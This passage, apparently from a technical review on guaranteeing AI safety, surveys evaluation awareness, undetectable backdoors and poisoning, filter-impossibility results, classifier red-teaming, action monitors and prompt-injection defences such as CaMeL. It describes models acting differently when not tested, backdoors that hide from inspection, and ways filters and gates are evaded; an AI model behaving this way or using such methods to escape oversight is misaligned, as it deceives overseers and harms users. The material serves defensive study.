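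### How well models recognise tests

Current tests are far less realistic than that. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave language models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked how likely each was to come from an evaluation. When one evaluation and one real interaction were picked at random, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had given the evaluation the higher rating 83 percent of the time. The human comparison group did so 92 percent of the time. Both did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats.

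A score of 83 percent means that some cutoff on the model's ratings would flag evaluations at least 40 percentage points more often than real interactions. A policy that changed its behaviour based on this flag could therefore act very differently in use than in tests, whatever the test results. Models have improved greatly since then, and researchers have built new measures such as *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of evaluation awareness in frontier models.

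A model that can classify transcripts as tests or real use when asked may not do so unprompted, and even if it does, its behaviour may not change. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between how models represent being in a test and whether they say so. If testers search a model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test" and find none, the model may still have noticed.

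These measurements weaken the evidence from tests that find no failures, especially for agents with tools, whose evaluations are easier to recognise and whose failures could do more damage. Failures that tests do find are still as informative as before.

### Planted backdoors

Someone can also build a policy like assistant B on purpose by giving a model a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes its behaviour when the input contains a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could use a backdoor to get any application approved, and sell this service to applicants.

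One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can produce:

1. The company adds a signature checker to the finished classifier.
2. The checker reads small details of an application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, as a signature.
3. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it works as before.

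Without the secret key, no efficient procedure that only queries the classifier can find even one input where its output differs from the original's. Someone who has seen several working triggers still can't make a new one. Both claims rest on the standard assumption that nobody can forge the signatures in a feasible amount of time.

Inspecting the weights may expose a checker added to a model, but it doesn't always help. For two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues hide the backdoor in the random numbers used to start training. The company can then use the agreed algorithm and data. Even with access to the weights and training data, no efficient method can distinguish the result from a model trained without a backdoor, if certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

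This also limits verifiers that prove an image classifier's answer stays the same under small changes to the image. Suppose an honest network has this property, but its backdoored counterpart gives a wrong answer after a small change to any input. An efficient verifier that never certifies the backdoored network must almost never certify the honest one either, because otherwise its results could be used to distinguish the two. To get a proof, the bank would need a network from a training method that rules out such backdoored counterparts.

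Goldwasser and colleagues consider three defences that don't require finding the backdoor. The company could prove that it ran the training correctly, including the choice of random numbers, but this takes a lot of computation and only suits a customer who knows exactly which algorithm to run. The bank could train the model a little further, though the signature backdoors can survive that. The bank could also add random noise to each application, but this works only if the bank knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes. A company that knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger to withstand it.

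A defender's prospects are better if the attacker can only tamper with the labels of training examples, as Kaneko's preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) shows. Suppose an attacker installs a trigger rule by training a model on 1,000 examples labelled as trigger or non-trigger. A defender with 1,000 labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training, and the resulting copy will recognise triggers about as well as the attacker's model. An attacker can't install a rule this way if it is too hard to learn from examples. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender both succeeded on a learnable rule, and neither did better than chance on a cryptographically hard one.

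The defender still needs examples of the trigger, which access to the weights doesn't provide. A bank might find its first examples by investigating fraudulent loans. Kaneko's result also doesn't cover an attacker who sets the weights directly or chooses the random numbers used in training.

### Searching for descriptions of bad inputs

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs on which a model behaves badly and train it to behave better on them. This fails for inputs that nobody can write. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes, and nobody has published the factors. Suppose a system behaves badly only when its input contains those factors. The system can check them by multiplying, but testers can't produce the input that would trigger the bad behaviour.

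Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a way around this, known as relaxed adversarial training. The search looks for a description of bad inputs, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". A person or AI overseer then estimates how likely such an input is in use, and how likely the model is to behave badly if it gets one. Training penalises the model according to the product of the two. For any description d,

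P(bad behaviour) ≥ P(d) × P(bad behaviour | d)

If 1 in 1,000 customers claims to work for the shop, and the assistant overpays 20 percent of them, we can conclude, without writing out the exact messages, that it overpays in at least 1 in 5,000 conversations.

However, the inequality gives only a lower limit on the risk, and a guarantee needs an upper limit. If the search finds only descriptions with tiny products, the model may be safe, or the search may have missed a description with a larger product. An upper limit would require descriptions that together cover every input, with an upper bound on bad behaviour for each.

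Estimating the second probability is also hard, because the overseer must understand the model's internals well enough to predict what it would do on inputs that nobody can run. Critics add that penalising bad behaviour the overseer can predict may produce a model whose bad behaviour is harder to predict. Supporters reply that the method only needs to work early, before the model can deliberately deceive.

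### Reading internal states

Santos-Grueiro's theorem assumes that testers see only behaviour, and he proposes adding the model's activations to the evidence. Somewhere in its network, Assistant B has to check whether the order number begins with 9 and then use the result to decide on the refund. Assistant A doesn't need that second step.

Finding the first step alone proves little. In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and could separate test prompts from real ones, but a harmless model might represent that difference just because the two kinds of text look different. Testers would need to show that it affects what the model does, for example by altering the activations that carry it and seeing whether refunds change. This would expose B if they altered the right activations, but if refunds did not change, they could not be sure that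 they had altered the right ones. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that some models can contain hidden backdoors that no efficient inspection will find.

Carlsmith values such methods but doubts they can soon give high confidence that nothing important is missing. He notes that people trust one another with great power on far less evidence than AI developers could collect. That may justify giving an AI system some trust, but a guarantee would require stronger evidence.

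### Caution on unfamiliar inputs

Developers can train a system to recognise new inputs and ask for help, instead of trying to predict what it will do on each one. Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that in some cases there is no better option. For example, a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty counter cannot tell from its training whether it is allowed to break a vase now in the way.

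Plaut and his collaborators tested this in CoinRun, a video game where an agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95 percent of the time. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall, still skilfully avoiding enemies. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor, and compared rules for when it should do so.

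Two simple rules did best. One asks for help when the agent's most likely action has a low probability, and the other asks at random with a fixed chance at each step. Some established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask. Plaut describes even the best results as moderate. Asking at random works in CoinRun because an agent that heads for the wall wastes time but does no harm, so the mentor can arrive late. But late help is no use to an assistant that has already paid out $5,000.

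A system that is faking good behaviour could also avoid asking for help. Plaut accepts this and presents the method as part of training, meant to produce systems that remain uncertain about their goals and so have a reason to ask. The method can't be used to check a system that already has other goals. Assistant B, for instance, could treat every real order as familiar and never ask anyone.

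## When is a guarantee over only some inputs enough?

An operator who can't predict what a model will do on unfamiliar inputs can still stop the model from acting on them. Suppose the shop has evidence about how its refund assistant behaves on a covered set S, such as the requests its web form allows. A gate in front of the assistant can test whether each input is in S and send all others to a fallback, such as a member of staff. Plaut's game-playing agent similarly handed control to a mentor when it was unsure.

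This arrangement can make a guarantee over S good enough for a system that receives all sorts of inputs, if four conditions hold:

1. The gate can check at run time whether an input belongs to S.
2. The fallback is itself safe.
3. S contains most of the useful work.
4. The system's own outputs don't carry it outside S.

The condition about useful work matters for value rather than safety, since a gate that rejects everything is as safe as the fallback.

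### Adding up the ways to fail

A violation can happen in three ways. The model can fail on a covered input, the gate can let through an uncovered input on which the model fails, or the fallback can fail. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so

chance of violation ≤ failure rate inside S + chance that the gate admits an uncovered input + chance that the fallback fails

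With a worst-case guarantee over S, the failure rate inside S is zero. The middle term counts every uncovered input that gets through as a violation, because the shop has no evidence about what the model does with it.

Take a million inputs, of which 5 percent, or 50,000, lie outside S. If the gate misses 2 percent of those, up to 1,000 uncovered inputs reach the model, and each could cause a violation. Suppose the model also fails on 1 in 10,000 covered inputs, which adds at most 95 violations on average. If the gate wrongly rejects 5 percent of the covered inputs, the fallback receives 47,500 covered inputs and 49,000 uncovered ones. If staff get 1 in 10,000 of these wrong, that adds about 10 violations. The total is at most about 1,105 violations, or 0.11 percent of all inputs.

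Nearly all of that comes from the gate's mistakes. Making the model ten times more reliable inside S would remove only about 86 of the 1,105, while halving the gate's misses would remove 500. The false alarms also take a lot of staff time. At ten minutes a case, the 96,500 inputs that go to staff would take about 16,000 hours.

The 5 percent and the 2 percent both describe ordinary customers, so the total puts no limit on what a fraudster can achieve.

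### Exact gates and learned ones

The web form allows an exact gate, because a few lines of code can check that the complaint is one of the twelve permitted reasons and that the customer has added no free text. The middle term of the bound is then zero for fraudsters as well as honest customers. Most of the small networks that Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified also allow exact gates, such as a check that a date is valid.

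Exactness also requires that S depend only on things the gate can observe. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft paper, prove a limit for cases where it doesn't. Take two situations that call for different safe decisions, and let δ be the largest difference in the probability of any observation between them. Let α be the risk that the gate permits something unsafe, and let β be how often the system may fail to be useful. Then

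α + β + δ ≥ 1

Suppose two customers send the same message about the same kind of order, but only one of them has returned the goods. If the shop wants to pay at least 95 percent of the honest customers automatically, β is 0.05. With nothing to tell the two apart, δ is 0, so the risk of paying the dishonest one is at least 95 percent. A weak clue with δ = 0.2 would lower that minimum only to 75 percent. Scanning returned parcels at the warehouse could reduce the risk, but a better classifier can't.

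When inputs are free text, operators usually have to rely on a learned out-of-distribution detector, which scores how unfamiliar each input is and rejects those that cross a threshold. A stricter threshold misses fewer unfamiliar inputs but rejects more familiar ones. As *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains, the best possible score is the ratio of the input's probabilities under the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but in practice nobody knows either distribution.

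A common way to detect unfamiliar text is to convert each token into an embedding, average the embeddings and measure how far the average lies from those of the training texts. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows how averaging can hide an anomaly. If every familiar text has one token near the point (1, 1) and another near (−1, −1), its average is near (0, 0). An unfamiliar text with tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1) also averages near (0, 0), although none of its tokens resembles a familiar one. The paper's detector learns which tokens to give more weight, so it keeps information about individual tokens that a plain average loses.

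The detector's threshold was set so that 95 percent of familiar texts passed. On a model that summarises news articles, the detector let in 4.67 percent of unfamiliar texts on average, compared with 27.84 percent for the best earlier method. It caught nearly all the Reddit posts and chat dialogues but missed 13 percent of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which look more like the training data.

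On a model that translates English into French, the better version of the detector let in 70 percent of unfamiliar texts on average, including 26 percent of texts about computing, 88 percent of legal texts and 94 percent of one collection of news. A detector that rejected 5 percent of all texts at random would let in 95 percent. In the example with a million inputs, about 2,300 uncovered inputs would reach the model at a miss rate of 4.67 percent, and 35,000 at a rate of 70 percent.

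*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for spotting harmful text. Its detector is trained only on safe prompts, about 40,000 of them. It compares the embeddings of a new text with those of its nearest neighbours among the safe prompts, and flags texts that don't fit. With the threshold set to catch 95 percent of harmful texts, it wrongly flagged 2.0 percent of safe prompts on one collection of offensive language and 3.5 percent on another. The best existing method in the comparison wrongly flagged 75.2 and 61.7 percent.

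These percentages measure false alarms, while those of Hofmann and colleagues measure misses, so they can't be compared directly. A detector that catches 95 percent would miss 2,500 of the shop's 50,000 uncovered inputs. The safe prompts came from collections of instructions and the harmful texts from collections of toxic language, so the detector may partly have recognised the type of text. Ganguly and colleagues argue that adversarial prompts must depart from typical language to work. This claim, like SmoothLLM's assumption, fits gibberish better than it fits a polite lie about a lost parcel.

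Large language models are harder to protect in this way because it is unclear what counts as familiar to them. Hofmann and colleagues note that the models' training data is often private and extremely broad, and that training has several phases with different data. They also caution that good results on a few test datasets may not hold for the many untested kinds of unfamiliar text.

A model can also act as its own gate. Plaut and his collaborators told 12 language models, working on 144 simulated tasks with tools, to quit whenever they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average safety score rose by 0.40 and the average helpfulness score fell by only 0.03. However, they did not compare this instruction with a general one to be careful, and another language model assigned the scores. We also can't calculate the miss rate used in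 the bound from an improvement in average scores.

Retrying can weaken any gate that makes mistakes. In an example from Wan and colleagues, a gate has a 5 percent chance of admitting each unsafe action, and the model keeps proposing actions until one gets through. If the gate's errors are independent, the chance that it admits at least one unsafe action is 40 percent after 10 proposals and 92 percent after 50. This can happen without an attacker, because many systems ask a model for another answer whenever a check fails. If the errors overlap completely, retrying makes no difference, but the operator rarely knows how much they overlap.

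The paper addresses this by having the gate choose the whole set of permitted actions before it sees any proposal. The relevant risk is then the chance that the set contains an unsafe action, which stays the same however many proposals the model makes.

### A fallback that works when needed

Engineers of aircraft and other physical systems have long combined a gate with a fallback, in a design known as the simplex architecture. Its originator, the computer scientist Lui Sha, summed up the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates it with a fast sorting program that nobody has managed to verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that somebody has:

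1. The fast program may rearrange the items in the list, but verified software prevents it from adding, changing or deleting any.
2. When it finishes, a checker goes through the list once to confirm that it is in order.
3. If the list is out of order, or the program takes too long, bubble sort does the job.

The output is always correct, whatever the fast program does. Sha notes that the guarantee would hold even if a person did the sorting.

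The result of a sort is easy to check, but when software is flying an aircraft, it may be impossible to tell whether a particular command is right. The simplex architecture instead checks whether the simple controller could still recover the aircraft after the command, which is easier to determine. The monitor allows the command if recovery would be possible and switches to the simple controller if not. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose main flight software is complex. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which by then had been in service for more than 25 years. The aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that this secondary controller can handle.

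Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied the design to neural networks controlling an inverted pendulum and a small rover. They could calculate a set of states from which the simple controller is sure to rebalance the pendulum. No equations covered all the dangerous situations for the rover, so they set limits on speed and distance from obstacles, as an engineer might. The pendulum therefore has the stronger guarantee. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the simplex architecture for a similar reason: completely verifying realistic systems with learned parts is not yet feasible.

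A fallback that works well on its own can still fail when combined with the component it backs up. Sha recommends verifying that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs in time, and that it works correctly despite the expected faults. Nesti and colleagues add that repeatedly switching between two controllers can make a system unstable. Copies of one learned component make poor fallbacks for each other because such components can share the same faults (*Synergistic Simplex*, 2026). If a shop used a second language model as its fallback, the same message might fool both models.

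A cautious fallback also limits how much the complex part can do. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, explain that the complex controller gets only as much freedom as the proof about the simple one allows. If the simple controller could recover from a speed of 10 metres per second, but the engineers can prove recovery only up to 6, the monitor has to intervene at 6. Jäger and colleagues give the complex controller more freedom by recalculating the provable region as conditions change and switching between several simple controllers. A better proof about the fallback can therefore make a system more useful without changing the model.

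### Conversations that leave the covered set

A system that acts repeatedly helps to create its own later inputs. To show that it stays inside S, one can use induction, which requires two facts:

- The system starts inside S.
- If it is inside S at one step, then whatever permitted action it takes and whatever input the gate admits next, it is still inside S at the following step.

Together they imply that the system never leaves S. The simplex monitor establishes the second fact by rejecting any command that would put the aircraft in a state from which the simple controller could not recover it.

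Chatbots can easily break this argument. Suppose the shop has tested its assistant on single messages, and its gate compares each new message with that set. A conversation then goes as follows:

1. A customer asks whether the shop will refund a broken lamp that cost 70 dollars. The assistant correctly answers yes.
2. The customer asks whether the shop also pays the 40 dollars for return postage. The assistant again correctly answers yes.
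3. The customer asks the assistant to pay what it has promised, and it makes a single payment of 110 dollars.

Each message is ordinary, so the gate admits all three. But a language model reads the whole conversation each time, and by the third message its input includes two of its own promises. No test input contained anything like that. The conversation had already left S at the second message, although no harm occurred until the third.

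The gate could check the entire conversation, but the shop would then need evidence about entire conversations, which vary far more than single messages. The shop could also restart the assistant for each message, with only the order record as background. Customers would then have to repeat themselves, and the record would have to include earlier payments, because otherwise the assistant might pay for the same lamp twice.

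A vehicle could likewise avoid every collision and still use up so much of its budget that it can't reach its remaining checkpoints. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) distinguishes between checking that each manoeuvre is safe and checking that a command leaves the whole mission possible.

When the gate can make mistakes, the risks add up over time. Wan and colleagues prove that over T steps,

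chance of violation ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

where α_t limits the risk that the permitted set at step t contains an unsafe action, and η limits the risk that the safety case for the fallback and its surroundings fails. An action counts as unsafe if it could prevent the fallback from working later, which is what makes the induction go through. With a risk of 1 in 100,000 per step and η of 1 in 1,000, the limit for 1,000 steps is 1.1 percent.

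The bound is the same for any model that proposes the actions, even if someone replaces the model partway through. An operator could therefore install a new model without redoing the safety argument, provided that the model can act only through the gate and can't influence which actions the gate permits. In the shop's first arrangement, by contrast, the guarantee over S applied to one particular model, so a replacement would need new evidence.

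### Declared operating domains

In automated driving, engineers call the covered set the operational design domain, the conditions they designed the system for. A manufacturer might choose motorways in daylight, without snow, at up to 100 kilometres per hour. The car can check its speed and its position on a map fairly precisely, but it has to recognise snow from its sensors, so part of the gate is a learned detector. The fallback is also harder to design than a refusal to pay a refund, since a car that stops on a motorway may cause an accident.

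Aviation regulators are adopting the same idea. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants evidence that an AI-based system performs safely within a declared operational domain. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants where that domain ends, what the system should not be used for, and whether the evidence covers abnormal and borderline conditions. It also suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification if something independent fully verifies its outputs, much as the checker does in Sha's sorting example. It warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, because the person needs training, a clear role and a workable way to take over.

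According to Stefani and colleagues (2026), who work on aircraft collision avoidance, EASA's guidelines require applicants to show that the domain of a learned component is complete. This is hard because a condition nobody thought of will be missing from both the domain's description and the tests. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into a domain for the learned component. For example, an airline might say that an aircraft flies only in good visibility, but the developers of its camera software need to know which ranges of brightness and contrast that implies.

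The rules may still change. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025, and in June 2026 it proposed a further issue of its guidance that also covers reinforcement learning and more advanced automation.

### Narrow tools and open-ended assistants

A guarantee over only some inputs suits a refund tool that accepts only an order number and one of twelve reasons. Code can check exactly whether each request is covered, and if one isn't, the tool can safely do nothing until a member of staff looks at the case. The tool is still useful if most refund requests fit the form. It also keeps no conversation history, so its earlier output can't take it outside the covered inputs, as long as the order record is up to date.

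Nearly all of this is difficult for an assistant that answers any question. People value it largely because it can handle requests nobody anticipated, so a covered set small enough to prove anything about would exclude much of its useful work. The gate would also have to judge what a message means. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) makes a related point about AI agents that change cloud infrastructure, which is that run-time safety systems usually enforce formal constraints on a system's state, while checks on meaning remain probabilistic. Refusing is often a safe fallback, but not, for example, when someone asks what to do about a poisoning. And if the assistant can browse the web or run programs, each result becomes part of its next input.

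A developer can still build a narrow tool into an open-ended assistant. The shop's assistant could chat freely and fill in the refund form for the customer, while separate software checks the form and makes the payment. The guarantee would cover payments but not what the assistant says about them. *GURU* (2026) uses a more elaborate version for engineering and operations, in which learned agents do the work, validated solvers and similar algorithms are the verified alternative, and a rules engine decides between them. This design suits tasks for which a validated solver exists. For much of what people ask an assistant to do, such as advising on a dispute with a landlord, no simple verified program could take over.

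## Can filters and action checks enforce the guarantee around an unchanged model?

When the shop's assistant only fills in a form and separate software makes the payment, the limit on refunds no longer depends on the model. An operator can check the prompt before the model reads it, the text the model writes, or the action the system is about to take. None of these checks changes the model's weights, but some support stronger guarantees than others.

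### One rule at three points

Suppose the shop wants to enforce its 100-dollar cap.

- A prompt filter reads the customer's message and has to predict whether the model will respond with an excessive refund.
- An output filter reads what the model has written, so it doesn't have to predict anything, but it must recognise every way of expressing an excessive payment.
- The payment tool receives an amount and refuses anything above 100.

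The tool's limit holds for every prompt and whichever model the shop installs, because money leaves the shop only through the tool and the tool never pays more than 100 dollars. A learned filter, by contrast, usually has only an error rate measured on test messages.

The argument assumes that the assistant has no other way to pay. If it can also issue gift vouchers or edit a customer's balance, each of those needs its own limit. The cap also doesn't stop the assistant from promising a customer 500 dollars. To prevent that, the shop needs a check on the assistant's text.

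### Constrained decoding

Some checks on text are as firm as the one in the payment tool. In constrained decoding, software tests every possible next token against a grammar while the model is writing, and sets the probability of each token that would break the grammar to zero. The model then picks from what is left. Suppose every payment call has the form refund(n), where n is a whole number from 0 to 100 and each digit is one token:

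1. After "refund(", the software allows only a digit.
2. After "refund(10", it allows another 0 or the closing bracket.
3. After "refund(100", it allows only the closing bracket.

*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) points out that this requires no change to the model or the prompt, but the operator must control the step that picks tokens. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that grammar-constrained decoding can run at close to the speed of ordinary decoding.

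Masking can support a worst-case guarantee because it gives forbidden tokens a probability of exactly zero. According to *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), any output the model completes fits the grammar, provided the software applies the grammar exactly. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the model completes its output. If the grammar permits a list of any length, the model could keep adding items forever.

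The guarantee doesn't cover meaning either. The call refund(100) fits the grammar whether or not the customer returned anything. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the examples of a valid database query that is wrong and a correctly formatted answer that is false. Researchers have tried to extend the method to rules about context and meaning. *AGDecode* (2026), one such attempt, describes these semantic methods as much more complex and time-consuming.

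Masking can also distort the choice among valid outputs. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) has an example in which one valid string should have a probability of 1/17 but gets 1/2. This happens, for instance, if a model gives all strings of five binary digits equal probability and the grammar permits only 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. The model starts with 0 half the time, and the mask then forces the remaining digits to be 0. In the shop, a badly designed grammar could similarly make some refund amounts far more common than the model's own probabilities imply. However, *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that for a fixed chain of reasoning, constraining only the final answer generally improves it.

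### Prompts that a cheap filter cannot recognise

Rules about meaning need a filter that can judge text, and operators usually want one that costs much less to run than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues, in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no such prompt filter can work. Their main theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model. Its developers can query the model while they train the filter, but the filter has no full access to the model's weights in use.
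- Harmless prompts vary a great deal, and the filter must accept nearly all of them.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is an encrypted message that its sender can create quickly but that nobody else can open without a long series of computations, even with many processors.

Under these assumptions, for any such source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that the filter can't distinguish from the harmless ones. Ball and colleagues construct the model so that it solves a puzzle hidden in the prompt and follows the instructions this reveals. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't have enough time even to detect it.

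They also prove stronger versions for models that cooperate with malicious users, by sharing a secret key with them or publishing a key for them to use. These versions need weaker cryptographic assumptions and rule out every efficient prompt filter, even those more powerful than the model. Another theorem covers filters that can rewrite prompts as well as reject them.

An output filter has more information because it receives both the prompt and the answer. But Ball and colleagues show that for any model, there is a second model of similar speed whose outputs are harmful by a particular standard, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs, even if the filter runs longer than the model. The standard is as artificial as the second model, since whether an output counts as harmful depends on a puzzle that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. It represents cases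 where harm is hard to foresee, such as a long business plan that subtly leads a company to exclude certain clients.

The paper concludes that developers can't make a model safe with filters that have no access to its internals, and that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment.

The theorems show that unfilterable models exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Ball and colleagues accept that their models' behaviour is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have mattered before. In 2016, attackers stole over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had seemed to be of only theoretical interest. This precedent is a good reason for caution, especially for a customer who gets a model from a supplier it doesn't trust, though it isn't evidence that a typical chatbot has such a flaw.

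The theorems' assumptions also don't hold in every deployment. The shop's web form, for example, accepts so few different inputs that a harmful prompt can't be disguised. The paper notes that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise in the output, as with a payment above 100 dollars. And the theorems don't cover a filter that reads the model's activations, which can use the results of the model's computation. The conclusion about judgment is therefore most convincing for harms that take as much insight to recognise as to produce. Even for those harms, moving the judgment into the model doesn't guarantee that the model will judge well.

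### How well safety classifiers perform

A theorem about the worst possible model is little help in predicting how well a filter works on a real one. The AI company Anthropic has published unusually detailed measurements of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a new version on real traffic without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05 percent of traffic, compared with 0.38 percent for the previous version. There can't be more false alarms than flags, so ordinary users would notice little.

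The flag rate doesn't measure how much harmful material gets through. To study that, Cunningham and colleagues paid people to look for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. They counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Queries per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
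| Separate filters for prompts and outputs | 13 | 695,000 | About 53,000 |
| One filter that reads each output together with its prompt | 2 | 226,000 | About 113,000 |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | About 114,000 |

Reading the prompt and the output together makes sense, but the evidence that it works better is weaker than it appears from the rates. If the combined filter had been no better than the separate ones, there would still have been about a one-in-five chance of finding two or fewer vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. The final system also uses probes, simple classifiers that read the protected model's activations. In over 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a strategy that got all eight answers in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

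These figures measure the effort needed to find a weakness, not the chance that a given attack fails. Someone who finds a working strategy can reuse it until the operator notices. Experts outside the paid programme found universal strategies against the two-filter cascade in the last row, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

Good results for one classifier don't carry over to others. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) tested two public classifiers meant to detect malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. Both recognised all three simple control examples, but neither flagged any of 19 attack cases. PromptGuard 2, one of the two, gave its "harmless" verdicts scores of at least 0.991. The test was small, and the classifiers received collections of files cut off at 512 tokens, not the agent's complete input. Still, it shows that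 a classifier's own confidence is weak evidence that its verdict is correct.

### Monitors that stop actions

An action monitor doesn't have to work out what a text will lead to. It sees each action as the system is about to take it, along with the actions so far, and either permits it or stops the system. Amer and colleagues, whose theorem on filters says that an exact one exists only for decidable policies, prove a counterpart for monitors. Their Theorem 2 treats a policy as a set of forbidden sequences of actions, where a sequence that is already forbidden stays forbidden however it continues. It states:

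- An exact monitor exists if and only if some procedure can tell, for every finite sequence of actions, whether the policy forbids it.
- If no such procedure exists, every sound monitor prevents infinitely many permitted sequences, and every permissive monitor lets through infinitely many forbidden ones.

The condition is easy to meet when the violation is an action on a fixed list. Nobody can currently tell from the code of the earlier program, which opens a safe if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, whether it will ever open the safe, but a monitor can block the action if the program attempts it. A monitor can also keep a record of earlier actions. For example, the payment tool can cap refunds at 100 dollars per order by adding up what it has already paid and blocking any payment that would take the total above that amount.

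This exactness requires a monitor that observes every relevant action and can stop it in time. That condition failed in incidents in 2026 in which AI agents reached systems outside their test environments.

A monitor also loses its advantage when the harm is in a message. The shop's monitor can detect that the assistant is about to send an email, but it has the same problem as a text filter in determining whether the email misleads the customer. Amer and colleagues prove that if the policy on messages is undecidable, no monitor can enforce it exactly. If the harm comes from what the recipient does next, a monitor on the recipient's actions may still be exact. For example, an email might persuade an employee to approve a 5,000-dollar refund, but the payment tool would block it.

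Testers can measure a monitor separately from the model by assuming the model has already failed. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserted malicious tool calls directly instead of trying to trick the model into writing them, so the results depended mainly on the enforcement software.

Practical monitors often enforce broader rules than a payment cap, and they make mistakes when they do. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose actions must pass a policy check and then run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files a program can change. The system completed 48 of 54 harmless tasks and let through 9 of 117 attempts to get round its rules. Claude Opus 5 without these controls let through 53 of 59, though on a different sample. The paper attributes the remaining refusals of harmless tasks to the policy check approving some write locations that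 the sandbox blocked.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Many agents read emails, web pages and files written by strangers. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions in that material and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Classifiers can catch some of these attacks, but Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about software security, argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that catching 99 percent is a failing grade because attackers will look for the other 1 percent.

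CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, restricts what such material can influence. Suppose a member of the shop's staff asks an assistant to refund the postage that a customer mentions in an email. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. A privileged model reads the request, but not the email, and writes a short program. The program fetches the email, extracts the amount and pays it to the customer's account.
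2. A quarantined model reads the email and returns the amount. It has no access to tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks these records. It might allow a payment only if the account number comes from the shop's own database.

The privileged model writes the program without seeing the email, so no email can add a payment to the program. This property is called control-flow integrity. The email can still affect the data the program uses. If the quarantined model returns 90 dollars instead of 12, the program pays 90 unless a policy or the payment cap stops it.

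The design also trusts whoever writes the request. In the shop's original chatbot, the customer writes it, so the shop would have to write the request itself and treat every customer message as untrusted data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the initial prompt as a gap in the design, along with manipulated outputs and side channels (indirect ways for information to leak).

CaMeL has no general proof that it tracks data completely, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found cases where it missed a flow of secret information. They built a programming language for agents with a machine-checked proof of noninterference, which roughly means that changing the untrusted inputs can't change the probabilities of any trusted result, apart from whether the program finishes. The proof covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes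 while it runs. A program can explicitly mark an untrusted value as trusted, which weakens the guarantee, but an auditor can see where this happens.

Their agent resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 runs on a set of banking tasks. In both failures, the user had asked it to pay whatever a file specified. A rule about where data comes from can't determine whether a file the user chose to rely on contains the right instructions.

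### What the restriction costs

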